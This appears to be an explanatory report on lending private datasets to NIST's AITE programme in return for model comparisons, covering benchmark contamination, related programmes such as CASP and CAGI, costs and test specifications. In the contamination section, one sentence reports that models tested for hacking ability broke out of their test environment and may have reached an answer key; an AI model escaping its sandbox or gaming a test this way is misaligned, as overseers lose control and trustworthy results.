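# Contributing domain datasets to government AI benchmarking in exchange for comparative model results

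## What is exchanged, and why the test data must be secret

A benchmark is a standard test used to compare artificial intelligence (AI) models and track their progress. It consists of a set of inputs, a task to perform on them and a rule for scoring the answers. Most well-known benchmarks are public, so anyone can check, rerun or copy them. Over time, their questions and answers tend to end up in the data that companies use to train new models. A model trained on this material can score well on the benchmark without being good at the subject.

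Some government test programmes try to get around this by using unpublished data. They ask researchers and other specialists for a dataset and a task, such as a few thousand images with one question to answer about each. In return, they run AI models on the data and tell the contributor how well each model did the task. The clearest case is the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, launched in July 2026. In the programme's question-and-answer page, *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, NIST describes the exchange mostly as a way to save labour, because contributors get a precise evaluation without having to build the extensive infrastructure it needs.

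A *data provider* is a person or organisation that supplies the dataset and the task. A *model provider* is a person or organisation that submits an AI model for testing. The *custodian* is the body that holds the secret test data and runs or supervises the tests. In AITE, the custodian is NIST. The custodian keeps the data *sequestered*, where model developers cannot see or copy them, to prevent *contamination*, the presence of test items or close variants of them in a model's training data.

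### How test items reach training data

Developers train large models on text from across the web, which includes public benchmarks. They try to filter the benchmarks out, with mixed success. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, which is public. In one of its datasets they found, word for word, at least 49.5% of the test puzzles from ZebraLogic, a logic puzzle benchmark. Olmo's developers had been reporting ZebraLogic scores, and have since fixed the error. In 2024, Xu and colleagues had already reported strong signs of leaked test data in about half of 31 models, as Trask, Messing and colleagues recount in *Double Blind Evals* (2026).

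Exact copies of test questions are easy to find because software can search for them. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) notes that deleting the original questions still leaves paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions of the problems, and training examples generated by other models. Any of these can help a model reach the right answer.

Testing can also leak a benchmark. When an evaluator sends questions to a model through a company's interface, the company receives them in plain text. Trask and colleagues doubt that contracts and no-logging promises can always keep the questions out of later training.

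Keeping a test set private prevents only some contamination, according to *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026). The paper sorts contamination into five kinds by the remedy that fails against each. Secrecy stops direct contamination, in which the test items themselves reach the training data, whether verbatim, translated or reworded, but not derivative contamination, in which the model has trained on the sources used to write the items. For example, if a private clinical genomics benchmark is built from published case reports, a model may already have trained on those reports even though no questions have leaked.

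A test can also become less useful over time. Suppose a question asks the model to predict, from older evidence, which gene causes a disease. If the model's training data come from after the discovery, the model only has to remember the answer. Angulo and colleagues call this temporal contamination. In distributional contamination, the items are new but follow a template so common in training data that the model can skip the reasoning the test was meant to measure. Models that do well on newly written word problems often fail once someone changes the names and numbers. Acquired contamination happens during the test, when a model with access to tools looks up the answer on the web or finds it in the test environment's files. In July 2026, models being tested for hacking ability broke out of their test environment, though accounts differ on whether they reached an answer key.

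The scheme works better as a list of questions than as a measuring instrument. When two outside coders applied it to published evaluation documents, they agreed only weakly. Their median kappa was 0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They differed mostly over when a category applied. But the argument about sources is hard to dismiss in the fields where governments want expert data, because specialists there publish their findings, and an unpublished dataset may still have published answers.

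### What contamination does to scores

The most direct way to measure the effect is to contaminate a model on purpose. For *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch in five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They added between 0 and 3,162 copies of the 5,000-problem test set from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, to the training text, and trained a separate model for each combination of size and number of copies. Models trained with ten copies or fewer scored about as badly as uncontaminated ones. At around 100 copies, scores rose sharply to the maximum.

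The researchers then tested the models on two altered sets of questions. They reworded the problems in the first set but kept the numbers. In the second, they kept the wording but changed the numbers, which also changed the answers. The models had reached their near-perfect scores by reciting memorized answers, so accuracy fell to between 0 and 0.04%, regardless of a model's size or how many copies of the original questions it had been trained on.

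These numbers can't be applied directly to commercial models, because a leaked test would be a far smaller share of a modern training corpus. The MATH test set has about 1.4 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and the largest model in the experiment trained on roughly 6.9 billion, so 100 copies made up about 2% of its training data. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that further training on fresh text diluted the effect, and that sampling the models' answers more randomly could eliminate it.

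Low scores do not prove that a leak had no effect, however. Besides accuracy, the team measured each model's loss on the correct solutions, meaning how badly the model predicts their text, and fitted it with a curve:

L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) · C^(−α(R))

Here C is the amount of computation spent on training, R is the number of copies, and C₀ and α are constants that the team fitted separately for each R. E(R) is the floor that the loss would approach with unlimited computation. The floor was 3.594 for clean training text and 0.0347 with 316 copies. A single copy brought almost all the models below 3.594. If the curve holds far beyond the sizes tested, which is far from certain, one copy of the test gives a model a lower loss than any amount of clean training of that kind could. The copy lowered the loss well before any change showed in the scores.

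Work on Olmo 3 suggests that a custodian can't make an old public benchmark clean again just by rewording it, because contamination goes beyond recitation. Spiesberger and colleagues looked for semantic duplicates, which are training examples that share no long run of words with a test item but pose the same problem, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. They compared benchmark items with about 260 gigabytes of Olmo's training text and had language models judge the closest matches. They found at least one semantic duplicate for every item of MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of the problems they took from CodeForces, a programming contest site. The filters that developers normally use caught very few of these duplicates, and the best single method removed 6.5%.

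To test the effect of such duplicates, the team split MuSR, a benchmark of 250 reasoning questions, in half. They wrote four disguised versions of each question in one half and put the resulting 500 examples into a training set of 10,000. They then trained three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on this set and compared each with a version of the same model trained on clean data. The contaminated models scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher on the half of the benchmark that had no duplicates in the training set.

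There are reasons to be cautious about the size of that gain. The figure of four duplicates per item came from MBPP, whose simple problems have many naturally occurring near-duplicates, while the team found none for MuSR in the parts of Olmo's data that they searched. Part of Olmo's gap arose because the clean comparison model fell from 57.4% to 51.0% during training. In a related experiment, disguised versions of ZebraLogic questions barely helped. Still, all three models improved, and they did so on questions that had not been leaked. The results may differ from those of Schaeffer and colleagues because of model ability. Their models were too small to solve competition mathematics, so they could only memorise a leaked test, whereas a capable model can learn to answer a whole family of questions from a few examples.

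Publishing half of a dataset and hiding the rest does not guarantee that the hidden half stays clean, because training on the public half can raise scores on both. Contamination can also distort the comparison between models that a data provider receives. It inflates some models' scores more than others, depending on what data each developer collected and, as Angulo and colleagues note, on the scale of the model, so the wrong model can rank first.

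### AITE, the NIST programme

NIST (2026) announced AITE, which is run by its Technology Test and Evaluation Division, on 27 July 2026. A NIST (2026) road map dated three days earlier gives the programme three purposes: to act as a neutral third party that hosts such tests, to use non-public data, and to measure the state of the art in many tasks and fields. NIST gives two reasons for wanting non-public data. One is to "remove the potential" for contamination, which is an overstatement if Angulo and colleagues are right that secrecy prevents only direct contamination. The other is that some owners of useful data do not want to distribute them publicly, and a sequestered test lets those data serve as a benchmark anyway.

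Participants join on one of two tracks. A data provider submits an original dataset that is inaccessible to others, along with a meaningful task, and NIST promises "careful measurements of top models" on it. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others on the same data and metrics. Anyone who abides by the participation agreement and the rules can join either track. NIST promises to protect both data and models as controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is government information that rules require agencies to protect even though it is not classified. NIST opened the programme with three tests of image interpretation, in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

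The road map has four phases:

| Phase | Additional tests and models that NIST will accept | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial | A very limited number | Practise building tests with outside collaborators and testing outside models |
| 2. Early growth | A small number | Widen the range of tasks, kinds of data and evaluation techniques |
| 3. Accelerated growth | A large number | Scale up the tests, models and techniques |
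| 4. Continuous growth | A large and growing number | Long-term growth, in line with emerging needs |

NIST has not set dates for these phases because the pace depends on its capacity and on how many people take part. It eventually wants hundreds of tests and a fully automated process.

Places for data are scarce in the early phases, and NIST selects providers by how easy their test would be to integrate into AITE and how much impact it would have. It has published no scale or weighting for either criterion. An important dataset that needs a new kind of scoring or months of cleaning could plausibly be passed over for a less important one that is easier to integrate. NIST tests models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows.

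The programme has made little public progress. At launch, NIST had results from a single model, listed in its *AITE Overview* as "Example Model 1", an open-source model from the autumn of 2025. NIST describes the programme in the overview as still in its initial phase, with the three launch tests. It names no outside data provider in the overview, the road map or the announcement, and its list of AI news had nothing further on AITE as of 5 December 2026. The comparison of leading models is all that a data provider gets in return, and NIST has not yet visibly delivered one to anyone. NIST will post the results on a public leaderboard, and its road map does not set aside a fuller version for the data provider.

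### Other routes into US government testing

Another part of NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was collecting private test data before AITE existed. It evaluates advanced models, particularly for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. It was originally the AI Safety Institute, and in the autumn of 2026 it was renamed again, becoming the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the name now on its NIST web page. The new name follows the federal government's adoption of "super intelligence" as a term for AI in general. In *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, Terrill (2026) reports that some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate.

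CAISI gets its private benchmarks by negotiation. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) lists "access to private benchmarks" as a benefit of both cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs), under which a federal laboratory and an outside organisation do research together, and data transfer agreements, which set what a recipient may do with supplied data. The listed partners include the AI evaluators METR and Scale AI, the biosecurity group SecureBio, the research institute RAND and two universities. CAISI can also share benchmarks that it has improved, so the contributor may get something back, but the slides do not offer comparative scores as the standard return.

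FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a benchmark that Scale AI unveiled in October 2026 under one of these agreements, dating from February 2025. It has 600 chemistry questions of the kind that could serve either a harmless or a dangerous purpose. The government picked the field, experts curated the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level training checked them. Scale withholds the data because it believes models overfit to widely distributed tests. It ran about 30 leading models on the benchmark itself. They generally answered roughly half of the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly.

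Scale builds evaluations for a living and could test the models without help, so it brought the government a finished evaluation, whereas AITE is for laboratories that have good data but no means of running a careful test. The two arrangements also differ in how sure a contributor can be that results will be made public. In June 2026 administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Publication has since resumed at least in part, as NIST's page for the centre now carries an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. NIST has made public results part of AITE's design, but that design is only a few months old and has not yet come under similar pressure.

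NIST has also looked into buying test data. In September 2025 it issued the *Sources Sought Notice for Dataset Generation, Annotation, and Translation for AI systems*, which requested information from companies that could create datasets for CAISI's evaluations, annotate existing ones, and translate text. Washington Technology's *NIST seeks contractors to build AI testing datasets for security and safety* puts the number of languages at 19. The datasets' subjects included cybersecurity, fraud, software engineering, and flattery by chatbots. The notice was market research, and NIST stated that it was not obliged to award a contract. In a purchase, the government would specify the data and pay the supplier a fee, whereas a data provider in AITE proposes its own dataset and task and receives measurements in return.

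Organisations can also bring data to the NIST AI Consortium, which had more than 290 member organisations by March 2026. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, members contribute expertise, products, data or models under a CRADA, and work in groups on subjects such as evaluation methods and templates for documenting datasets. Foreign organisations may apply, but individuals may not. NIST does not guarantee that it will use what a member offers, and it does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium, so the consortium is unsuitable for someone who wants to find out which model reads their images best.

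### Comparable programmes abroad

Governments elsewhere have tested models on private data, but in the known cases the data came from the government's side. In trials that Trask and colleagues report, Singapore's AI safety institute ran a Google DeepMind model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on a private set of prompts about harmful content in Singapore's context. The technical set-up kept the prompts from Google and the model's inner workings from the institute. In 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute took part in an earlier, much smaller trial of the same idea with the AI company Anthropic. That trial used GPT-2, a model already long out of date, and five rows of a biology dataset that the institute hosted, so it tested little beyond whether the technical set-up worked.

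Neither trial included an open call for outside datasets or a promise of comparative scores to their suppliers, and neither involved the European Union. Two cases are too few to show whether another government runs an exchange like AITE's, so a data provider outside the United States may want to ask its own national institute.

The most similar arrangement may be MedPerf, a platform of the industry consortium MLCommons that lets hospitals and other institutions evaluate medical AI on their private data. With MedPerf, the data never leave the institution, whereas AITE requires the data provider to give the dataset to the custodian before anyone can test a model on it.

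## Deciding whether to contribute: what a data provider gains and gives up

A laboratory that lends AITE a dataset learns how well leading models perform its task on its kind of data. General benchmarks can't supply this, because a model that excels at mathematics or coding may still misread images from a particular instrument. NIST warns that results on AITE's existing tasks should not be expected to carry over to new data and tasks. If so, a laboratory that wants to know how well models handle its own images needs to have them tested on those images, by NIST or someone else.

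The second gain is a neutral tester. A laboratory that publishes its own ranking of models has to persuade readers that it chose the prompts and scoring rule fairly, which is harder if it consults for one of the companies or sells a rival tool. NIST doesn't sell models. It also doesn't endorse products, so a data provider can't present the top score as a government recommendation.

In its road map, NIST (2026) commits to showing the dataset, task, metric, scores and uncertainty for each named model. That is enough to choose a model, but the list does not include individual errors, from which a laboratory would learn the most about its own task.

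Many data providers probably also hope to influence developers, who may work on a task if they see their models fail at it. NIST doesn't promise this, and the best evidence comes from an older biology programme, described below.

### What the data provider gives up

The first thing a data provider gives up is expert time. In *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*, Cioppa, Blua and colleagues (2026) discuss secret test sets for models that find damaged buildings after a disaster. In the strictest kind, only an independent evaluator holds the data, and nobody releases them even after the test. They mainly question whether anyone has the money and organisation to collect and label data on those terms. Someone has to commission and pay for each new high-resolution satellite image, with no guarantee that it will be good enough. A laboratory that already has images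 avoids the cost of collecting them but still has to label them. While the dataset stays secret, the laboratory also gives up the citations and the results from other researchers that publishing it can bring.

The second drawback is a delay in publishing. AITE accepts only datasets that are inaccessible to others, and NIST's road map gives no date after which a provider may publish, so the provider has to settle one in the agreement. An open-ended wait matters little to a laboratory with images left over from a finished project, but a great deal to a doctoral student whose thesis depends on them or a group that fears a competitor will publish first.

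If the data leaked, the provider would permanently lose both the test and the first claim to publish. Cioppa and colleagues also point out that every score returned to a developer reveals a little about the hidden data, so a secret test set becomes less reliable the more it is used, even if nobody steals it.

Finally, NIST publishes the scores, so a company that contributes data to find out which model suits its work gets no head start on its competitors. The company still knows better than they do how closely the test resembles its daily work. For a publicly funded laboratory, open results are hardly a drawback.

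### Lending protein structures to CASP

Scientists have accepted a similar bargain since 1994 in the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), which every two years tests methods for computing the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Experimental laboratories tell the organisers about structures they have solved, or are about to solve, but have not made public. The organisers release only each molecule's sequence of building blocks, and prediction groups submit models of its shape. Independent assessors then compare the models with the experimental result. By the organisers' count, CASP obtained 1,300 such structures over its first sixteen rounds.

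CASP asks for only a short delay. Under its *Target Submission Instructions*, a contributor must be able to keep the structure on hold for at least four weeks after submitting it. Predictors have two to four weeks to work on each target, and until it closes the contributor cannot release the structure in a preprint, a conference abstract or a picture on a web page. The organisers need the experimental data by September, but will keep them confidential after that if the contributor wishes. They enforce the rule on early publication. In slides introducing the 2024 round, CASP16, the organiser Kryshtafovych listed two targets cancelled because preprints were already public, and three more for which no structure was available.

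Besides providing scores, CASP invites contributors to co-author papers in a special journal issue, where they examine the predictions of their own molecules. *Protein Target Highlights in CASP16* (Alexander, Follonier and colleagues, 2025) collects a dozen of these accounts. One group contributed three structures of antibodies attached to a protein of respiratory syncytial virus. Predictors did very well on two, but all failed on the third. The contributors found that neither of the usual explanations, a long binding loop or a small area of contact, applied. A team that had solved the structure of a bornavirus's copying machinery judged that 34 of 71 models would have led it to biological conclusions similar to those from the experiment. In a third case, 33 of 63 groups wrongly predicted that a long, straight viral fibre would fold into a ball. A laboratory can use findings like these to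 decide when to trust a prediction and when to do the experiment anyway.

Sometimes the contributor's own data improve. In the 2020 round, the organisers gave models to experimental groups that had not yet managed to solve seven structures. The groups solved four of them with the models' help, and another group improved a structure it had already solved. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2024 an assessor suggested possible corrections to three of the contributed structures. AITE could offer something similar by telling a data provider where several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the reference label (the answer treated as correct). Some of those labels would turn out to be wrong, and a table of average scores can't show which ones to check.

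Participation in CASP has held up among both predictors and data providers. CASP registered 209 prediction groups for the 2024 round, and 269 had registered by the middle of the 2026 season (CASP, 2026). In 2024, 56 laboratory groups from 15 countries suggested 103 structures. The 2020 round received 52 in time for assessment, but comparing the two figures overstates the growth because the 2024 round also covered RNA and drug-like molecules. The organisers report that good targets have become harder to obtain because CASP now concentrates on problems that current methods can't solve. Laboratories are still willing to lend data, but data that would make an informative test is scarce.

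### Did CASP change what developers worked on?

CASP is the best evidence that lending data can steer a field. UC Davis Genome Center's *CASP and the Nobel Prize-Winning Breakthrough of AlphaFold* credits the programme with a pivotal role in developing and validating AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. The centre is CASP's home institution, so it has an interest in the claim. CASP's role in validation is easy to accept, as AlphaFold2's 2020 results convinced biologists because nobody could have looked up the answers. Its contribution to AlphaFold's development is harder to judge, since we can't know what would have happened without it.

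A test also can't create progress when models have too little data to learn from. Deep learning still does no better than older methods on RNA structures, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of structures, holds far fewer of them than of proteins. If they are right, a laboratory whose main aim is better models of RNA might achieve more by publishing its structures for training than by withholding them for a test.

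AITE may also have less influence than CASP because developers will see neither its data nor its labels. CASP's predictors see each sequence and can usually compare their models with the true structure a few months later, so they learn what went wrong. Cioppa and colleagues observe that making a test fully private increases users' trust in the results but reduces developers', because the data is unknown to them. A developer may disregard a low score that it can't investigate. NIST has published too few results to show whether this happens.

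Developers also leave once a problem looks solved. Randolph reported in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* (August 2026) that AlphaFold had largely done what it was built for. CASP has responded by moving to harder problems, such as antibodies bound to their targets. CASP (2026) says its main goal for the current round is to bring about breakthroughs where deep learning has not yet produced them.

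### Lending patients' genomes to CAGI

The Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation (CAGI) runs similar tests on genetic data. One regular contributor is the Rare Genomes Project at the Broad Institute, which sequences the DNA of families with undiagnosed diseases that probably have a single genetic cause. According to CAGI's *Identify diagnostic variants in children with rare disease* (2025), the project supplied data on 64 families for the seventh edition. The data for 14 families included their diagnoses, as examples. Another 30 families, some diagnosed and some not, made up the scored test, and the remaining 20 were all undiagnosed.

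For each patient, participants could list up to 100 candidate genetic variants, with a probability that each one caused the disease. The project's analysts planned to re-examine the more likely candidates from the best teams. If clinical tests confirm a candidate, the family can receive the result through its doctor. After the sixth edition, two families with previously unsolved cases got a diagnosis this way. Few families benefited, but the project thought the exchange was worth repeating.

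The Rare Genomes Project asked participants questions that it could not answer itself. Scoring requires known answers, so a provider that submits only labelled cases learns about the models but nothing new about its subject. A laboratory negotiating with a custodian could ask to include some unlabelled cases and receive the models' answers to them, though NIST has not announced such an option.

Human data also bring obligations that protein structures do not. For CAGI, an institution had to sign a separate form for each person who would handle the data. In earlier editions, these approvals had taken from a few days to several weeks. CAGI sent the files encrypted, shared the passwords through a secure channel, and required participants to destroy the data afterwards and not try to identify anyone. It needs these safeguards because it gives the data to every participating team. AITE's custodian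 keeps the data in one place, which should mean fewer signatures, but the families' consent still has to cover the use.

### Payment and authorship

CASP rewards its contributors with authorship and with knowledge about their own molecules. The organisers of *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of expert-level questions (Phan et al., 2025), offered both authorship and money. People whose questions were accepted could become co-authors of the paper, and the $500,000 prize pool provided $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Because the two rewards were offered together, nobody can tell which of them drew the contributors.

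Prizes of this size make sense for a single question, which one expert can write without asking anyone's permission. A set of several thousand labelled images may take a whole grant to produce, and $5,000 would not pay for the labelling. Authorship costs the organisers almost nothing, and academics value it because their careers depend on it, but it means much less to a hospital or a manufacturer. NIST's road map offers neither prizes nor authorship, but a data provider can ask for the right to write its own paper about the results, which would bring AITE's terms closer to CASP's.

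Both programmes also favour difficult material. *Humanity's Last Exam* took only questions that leading models had failed to answer. CASP's rule of thumb for contributors is that a structure AlphaFold3 can model well is probably not worth submitting. This selection makes sense for an organiser who wants to find the limits of current methods, but it means the scores understate how well the models do on ordinary work in the field. A data provider who wants to know whether a model can handle routine work should submit a normal day's images, including the easy ones.

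### Testing alone, publishing or selling

A laboratory can test the models itself. It then sees every answer, can try different prompts, and can retest on the day a new model appears, without waiting for NIST. But it gives up having a neutral evaluator, and it has to send its images to the companies whose models it tests, unless it uses only models it can download and run on its own machines.

Running a test well for many outsiders is expensive. NIH's *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)* (2024) records an award of $638,990 for that fiscal year. If the previous year's award was about the same, a two-year CASP round costs nearly $1.3 million, or roughly $12,700 for each of the 101 targets assessed in 2024. This is only a rough guide, because the grant also covers meetings and other work. A laboratory with one dataset and no duty to the public could spend much less.

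The second alternative is an open benchmark. *QCalEval* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is one in a field close to AITE's own quantum test. Quantum computers need constant adjustment, and engineers decide what to adjust by looking at plots of measurements. QCalEval has 243 samples from 22 kinds of experiment, with six questions about each. The questions range from describing the plot to judging whether the experiment worked and what to do next. Of the general-purpose models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest mean score, 72.3 out of 100. Newer models have replaced those the team tested in spring 2026, so the score is best read as a starting point.

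Because their test is open, Cao and colleagues could do things that a contributor to a sealed test can't easily do. They showed the models some labelled examples before each question, which raised the leading closed models' scores on diagnosis by as much as 29 points and made many open-weight models worse. That difference would be useful to a laboratory choosing a model. Anyone can now check the questions, rerun the test or add a model, and the authors, who come from thirteen institutions, get credit for a published paper. In exchange, they have permanently given up the secrecy of their questions, which can now enter future training sets.

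The third alternative is to sell the data. The US government has explored buying test data, and AI companies pay for expert material, sometimes for whole benchmarks, as OpenAI did when it funded the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. A sale brings in cash, but if the buyer trains on the data, they can no longer be used to test that buyer's models. The order of these choices matters because after publication, or after most sales, the data no longer meet AITE's condition that others have no access to them. A laboratory can lend its data first and publish or sell them later, if the agreement allows it and nothing leaks.

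### A worked comparison

Suppose a laboratory has 2,000 unpublished images and wants to know which of ten models reads them best. The figures in this example are invented. Two experts each spend three minutes labelling every image, which takes 200 hours in total. At $100 an hour, labelling costs $20,000. The laboratory pays this however it tests the models, so this cost doesn't affect the comparison between testing methods.

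The other assumptions are that writing down the task and scoring rule takes 30 hours, negotiating with a custodian and handing over the data takes another 30, building test software takes 150, documenting the data for public release takes 40, and each model costs two cents per image to run. For both private options, the laboratory estimates a 2% chance of a leak that would cause $50,000 in damage, an expected loss of $1,000.

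| Cost apart from labelling | Lend to a custodian | Test privately | Publish a benchmark |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Task and scoring rule | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Agreement and handover | $3,000 | – | – |
| Test software | – | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Model fees | – | $400 | $400 |
| Documentation for release | – | – | $4,000 |
| Expected loss from a leak | $1,000 | $1,000 | – |
| Total | $7,000 | $19,400 | $22,400 |

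Lending the dataset is $12,400 cheaper than private testing, but the table doesn't include the cost of delaying publication. If each month of delay costs the laboratory $1,500, the saving is gone after a little more than eight months.

The result depends heavily on the cost of writing the test software. Coding agents can now write much of a simple test program, and if an agent cuts the work from 150 hours to 30, private testing costs $7,400. Lending the dataset then saves only $400, which eight days of delay would use up. Lending saves more if the laboratory wants to repeat the tests as new models come out. If it wants four further rounds, each costing $400 in fees and $1,000 in staff time, a custodian that runs them for free saves it another $5,600. It would then take four months of delay to use up the savings.

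So NIST's main selling point, that contributors don't have to build infrastructure, is worth less than it was a few years ago to a laboratory with a simple task and a competent programmer. It is worth more when the scoring is complicated or the tests will go on for years. The table doesn't measure the value of a neutral tester or of the credit that a public benchmark brings, and either could outweigh all the other entries. A laboratory that NIST turns down loses little, since it can use the same task description for its own test.

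### How contributors shape the results

These exchanges draw on people who have good data, time to label it and no urgent need to publish, so it is reasonable to expect fewer datasets from small laboratories, poorer countries and fields where groups compete to publish first. In CASP's 2024 round, groups in the United States and the United Kingdom supplied 62 of the 103 suggested structures. That may only reflect where structural biologists work, and the count alone doesn't show that these requirements kept anyone out.

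Commercial secrecy probably also affects which data appear. CASP obtained datasets from drug companies for the first time in 2024, three from Roche and one from Idorsia. They show how small molecules attach to well-known drug targets, and the public archive already held some similar structures. Kryshtafovych and colleagues call the resulting test relatively easy. Companies would plausibly lend data from programmes that are no longer sensitive, although the organisers don't give the companies' reasons. NIST prefers datasets that are easy to integrate, which could similarly push AITE towards tidy images with one clear answer each.

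A contributor may also have its own models to promote. NVIDIA led the work on QCalEval and also released Ising Calibration 1, a model adapted to the task. Its mean score was 74.7, higher than that of any general-purpose model in the comparison. Cao and colleagues clearly label it as a specialised model, and outsiders can inspect the questions, so readers can judge the result for themselves. With a sealed test, they would have to trust the custodian. CASP bars its assessors from competing in the parts they assess. NIST's road map doesn't address an organisation that joins both of AITE's tracks. A custodian could at least disclose the connection and exclude that organisation's models from the ranking on the data it contributed.

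QCalEval also shows that NVIDIA raised a model's mean score by about 19 points, from 55.5, by training it for one subject. A developer that sees a poor result on AITE's leaderboard, listed with the dataset's name and the task, learns what kind of data to buy. This involves no copying, and a data provider who wants better models may welcome it. But the leaderboard would then partly measure who had bought similar data, and a high score would reveal less about how a model handles unfamiliar scientific images. A provider that also sells data would have a reason to submit the tasks that models do worst, because low scores could increase demand for its data. Nobody has documented either effect in AITE.

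## Preparing the dataset, the task and the reference labels

A contributing laboratory has to turn its raw data into a *test specification*, the document that fixes a test's task, data, prompts, reference labels and metric. NIST has published one for each of AITE's three launch tests. They are two or three pages long and follow much the same template, so they give a fair idea of what NIST will want from a data provider.

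The quantum test is about quantum dots, semiconductor structures so small that they can trap single electrons. To set up a device, an engineer varies two control voltages and plots the electrical response. Lines on this plot, called a charge stability diagram, mark where an electron enters or leaves, and their pattern shows whether the device has formed no dot, one dot or two. NIST (2026) gives the model a small patch of a diagram and asks for the probability of each state. Each of the 641 patches is one *trial*, meaning one test item put to a model once.

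The genomics test has 10,000 trials. Sequencing machines read DNA in fragments, and software lines up the fragments against a reference genome and lists the variants, the places where a person's DNA differs from the reference. NIST (2026) shows the model an image of the sequencing data for a small region and a list of supposed variants, and asks whether all of them are correct. For the public safety test, NIST (2026) took 9,000 still frames from videos and grouped them in threes to make 3,000 trials. The model answers, yes or no, whether the three frames show evidence of a public safety event.

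Each specification names one or more "task champions", a term that NIST doesn't define. The genomics champion is Justin Zook, a co-author of widely used public benchmarks for genome sequencing. The quantum test has four champions, including Justyna Zwolak and Brian Weber. Zwolak and Weber published a method for labelling these diagrams. A champion seems to be a specialist who shapes the task and can vouch for the labels. An outside laboratory should ask whether one of its own people will be a champion, because someone has to answer questions about doubtful images long after the labelling is finished.

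### Showing that the data are new

NIST has not published a procedure for proving that a dataset meets AITE's condition of being inaccessible to others. A laboratory can begin by listing its raw files, everyone who has held a copy, and every place where part of the data has appeared, including easily forgotten ones such as theses, conference slides, shared code folders and commercial chatbots into which someone pasted images. It can then search the field's public collections. Comparing whole files isn't enough for image patches, because a patch may be a crop of a published scan. The laboratory has to process the public scans in the same way as its own and look for each patch inside them.

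This search won't catch derivative contamination, in which the images are new but the sample or the answers have already been published. NIST's documents don't show whether the genome and quantum-dot data have this problem.

NIST based the genomics labels on a "highly accurate assembly from multiple sequencing technologies". An assembly is a long sequence that software pieces together from fragments. NIST doesn't name the genome, but a well-known assembly fits this description. *A complete diploid human genome benchmark for personalized genomics* (Hansen, Dwarshuis and colleagues, 2026), which Zook co-authored, describes a nearly complete sequence of HG002, the genome of a volunteer. Laboratories around the world use this volunteer's DNA to test their methods. The team has posted versions of the assembly online since November 2022, and NIST also offers HG002 benchmark files for download.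 If AITE's images show HG002, the answers have been public for years, even if the images are new.

NIST may have used a different genome, such as the complete assembly from a pancreatic cancer cell line that *New GIAB preprint about HG008 assembly and new benchmarks* (Zook, 2026) announced in May 2026, or one that nobody has published. An easy check is to give models the text of each trial without the image. If they still score above chance, they either have memorized the genome or can identify the wrong variants from the wording alone, and the test needs repair in both cases.

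For quantum dots, the obvious place to look for overlap is QFlow 2.0, a public collection that NIST hosts. It includes 756 small, hand-labelled diagrams from real devices, according to *From Simulation to Experiment* (Díaz Moreno, Khalili and colleagues, 2025). Weber and Zwolak wrote in *QDA2* (2023) that they would add all the data they labelled to QFlow 2.0. NIST dates AITE's patches to April 2026, but the template has a single line for creation and collection, so the date could refer to the original measurements or to the day someone cut up older scans. There is no evidence that any of the patches come from public scans. A laboratory with similar data should also check the collection at Delft University of Technology, which *Reconstructing Quantum Dot Charge Stability Diagrams with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes as a curated part of about 120,000 measurements.

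Overlap between training and test data does not always distort a comparison. Díaz Moreno and colleagues trained five kinds of neural network on patches from 1,000 simulated devices, then tested them on other patches from those devices and on patches from 50 new simulated devices. Scores and rankings hardly changed, so training on the same devices gave the networks little advantage. But the new devices came from the same simulator with the same range of settings, and real devices may vary more. The networks also had no published answers to memorise, which is the main worry with a famous genome.

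### Choosing a task and writing the question

NIST's *FAQs* calls it essential to test models on data that reflect the actual application. When Díaz Moreno and colleagues moved from simulated diagrams to real ones, the ranking of the five networks changed substantially, and the network that had done best on simulated data was no longer the best. Simulated images are easy to produce and come with perfect labels, but a laboratory that submits them may learn which model is best at reading simulations rather than which is best at reading real diagrams.

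*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmarks recommends that evaluators first write down what they want to measure and how they will use the results. According to the draft, such benchmarks suit structured tasks whose answers can be checked and stay the same over time. They work less well for matters of taste or work that a person and a model do together.

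AITE's three tasks fit this advice, though they are narrow. For example, an engineer who knows that a patch shows two dots still has to decide which voltage to change. NIST describes each task as a basic ability and plans to add harder ones later. A good score has little practical value if nobody would act differently on the answer, so a data provider could look for a decision that people in the laboratory make many times a week, from the same material the model will see, and where a mistake wastes time or money.

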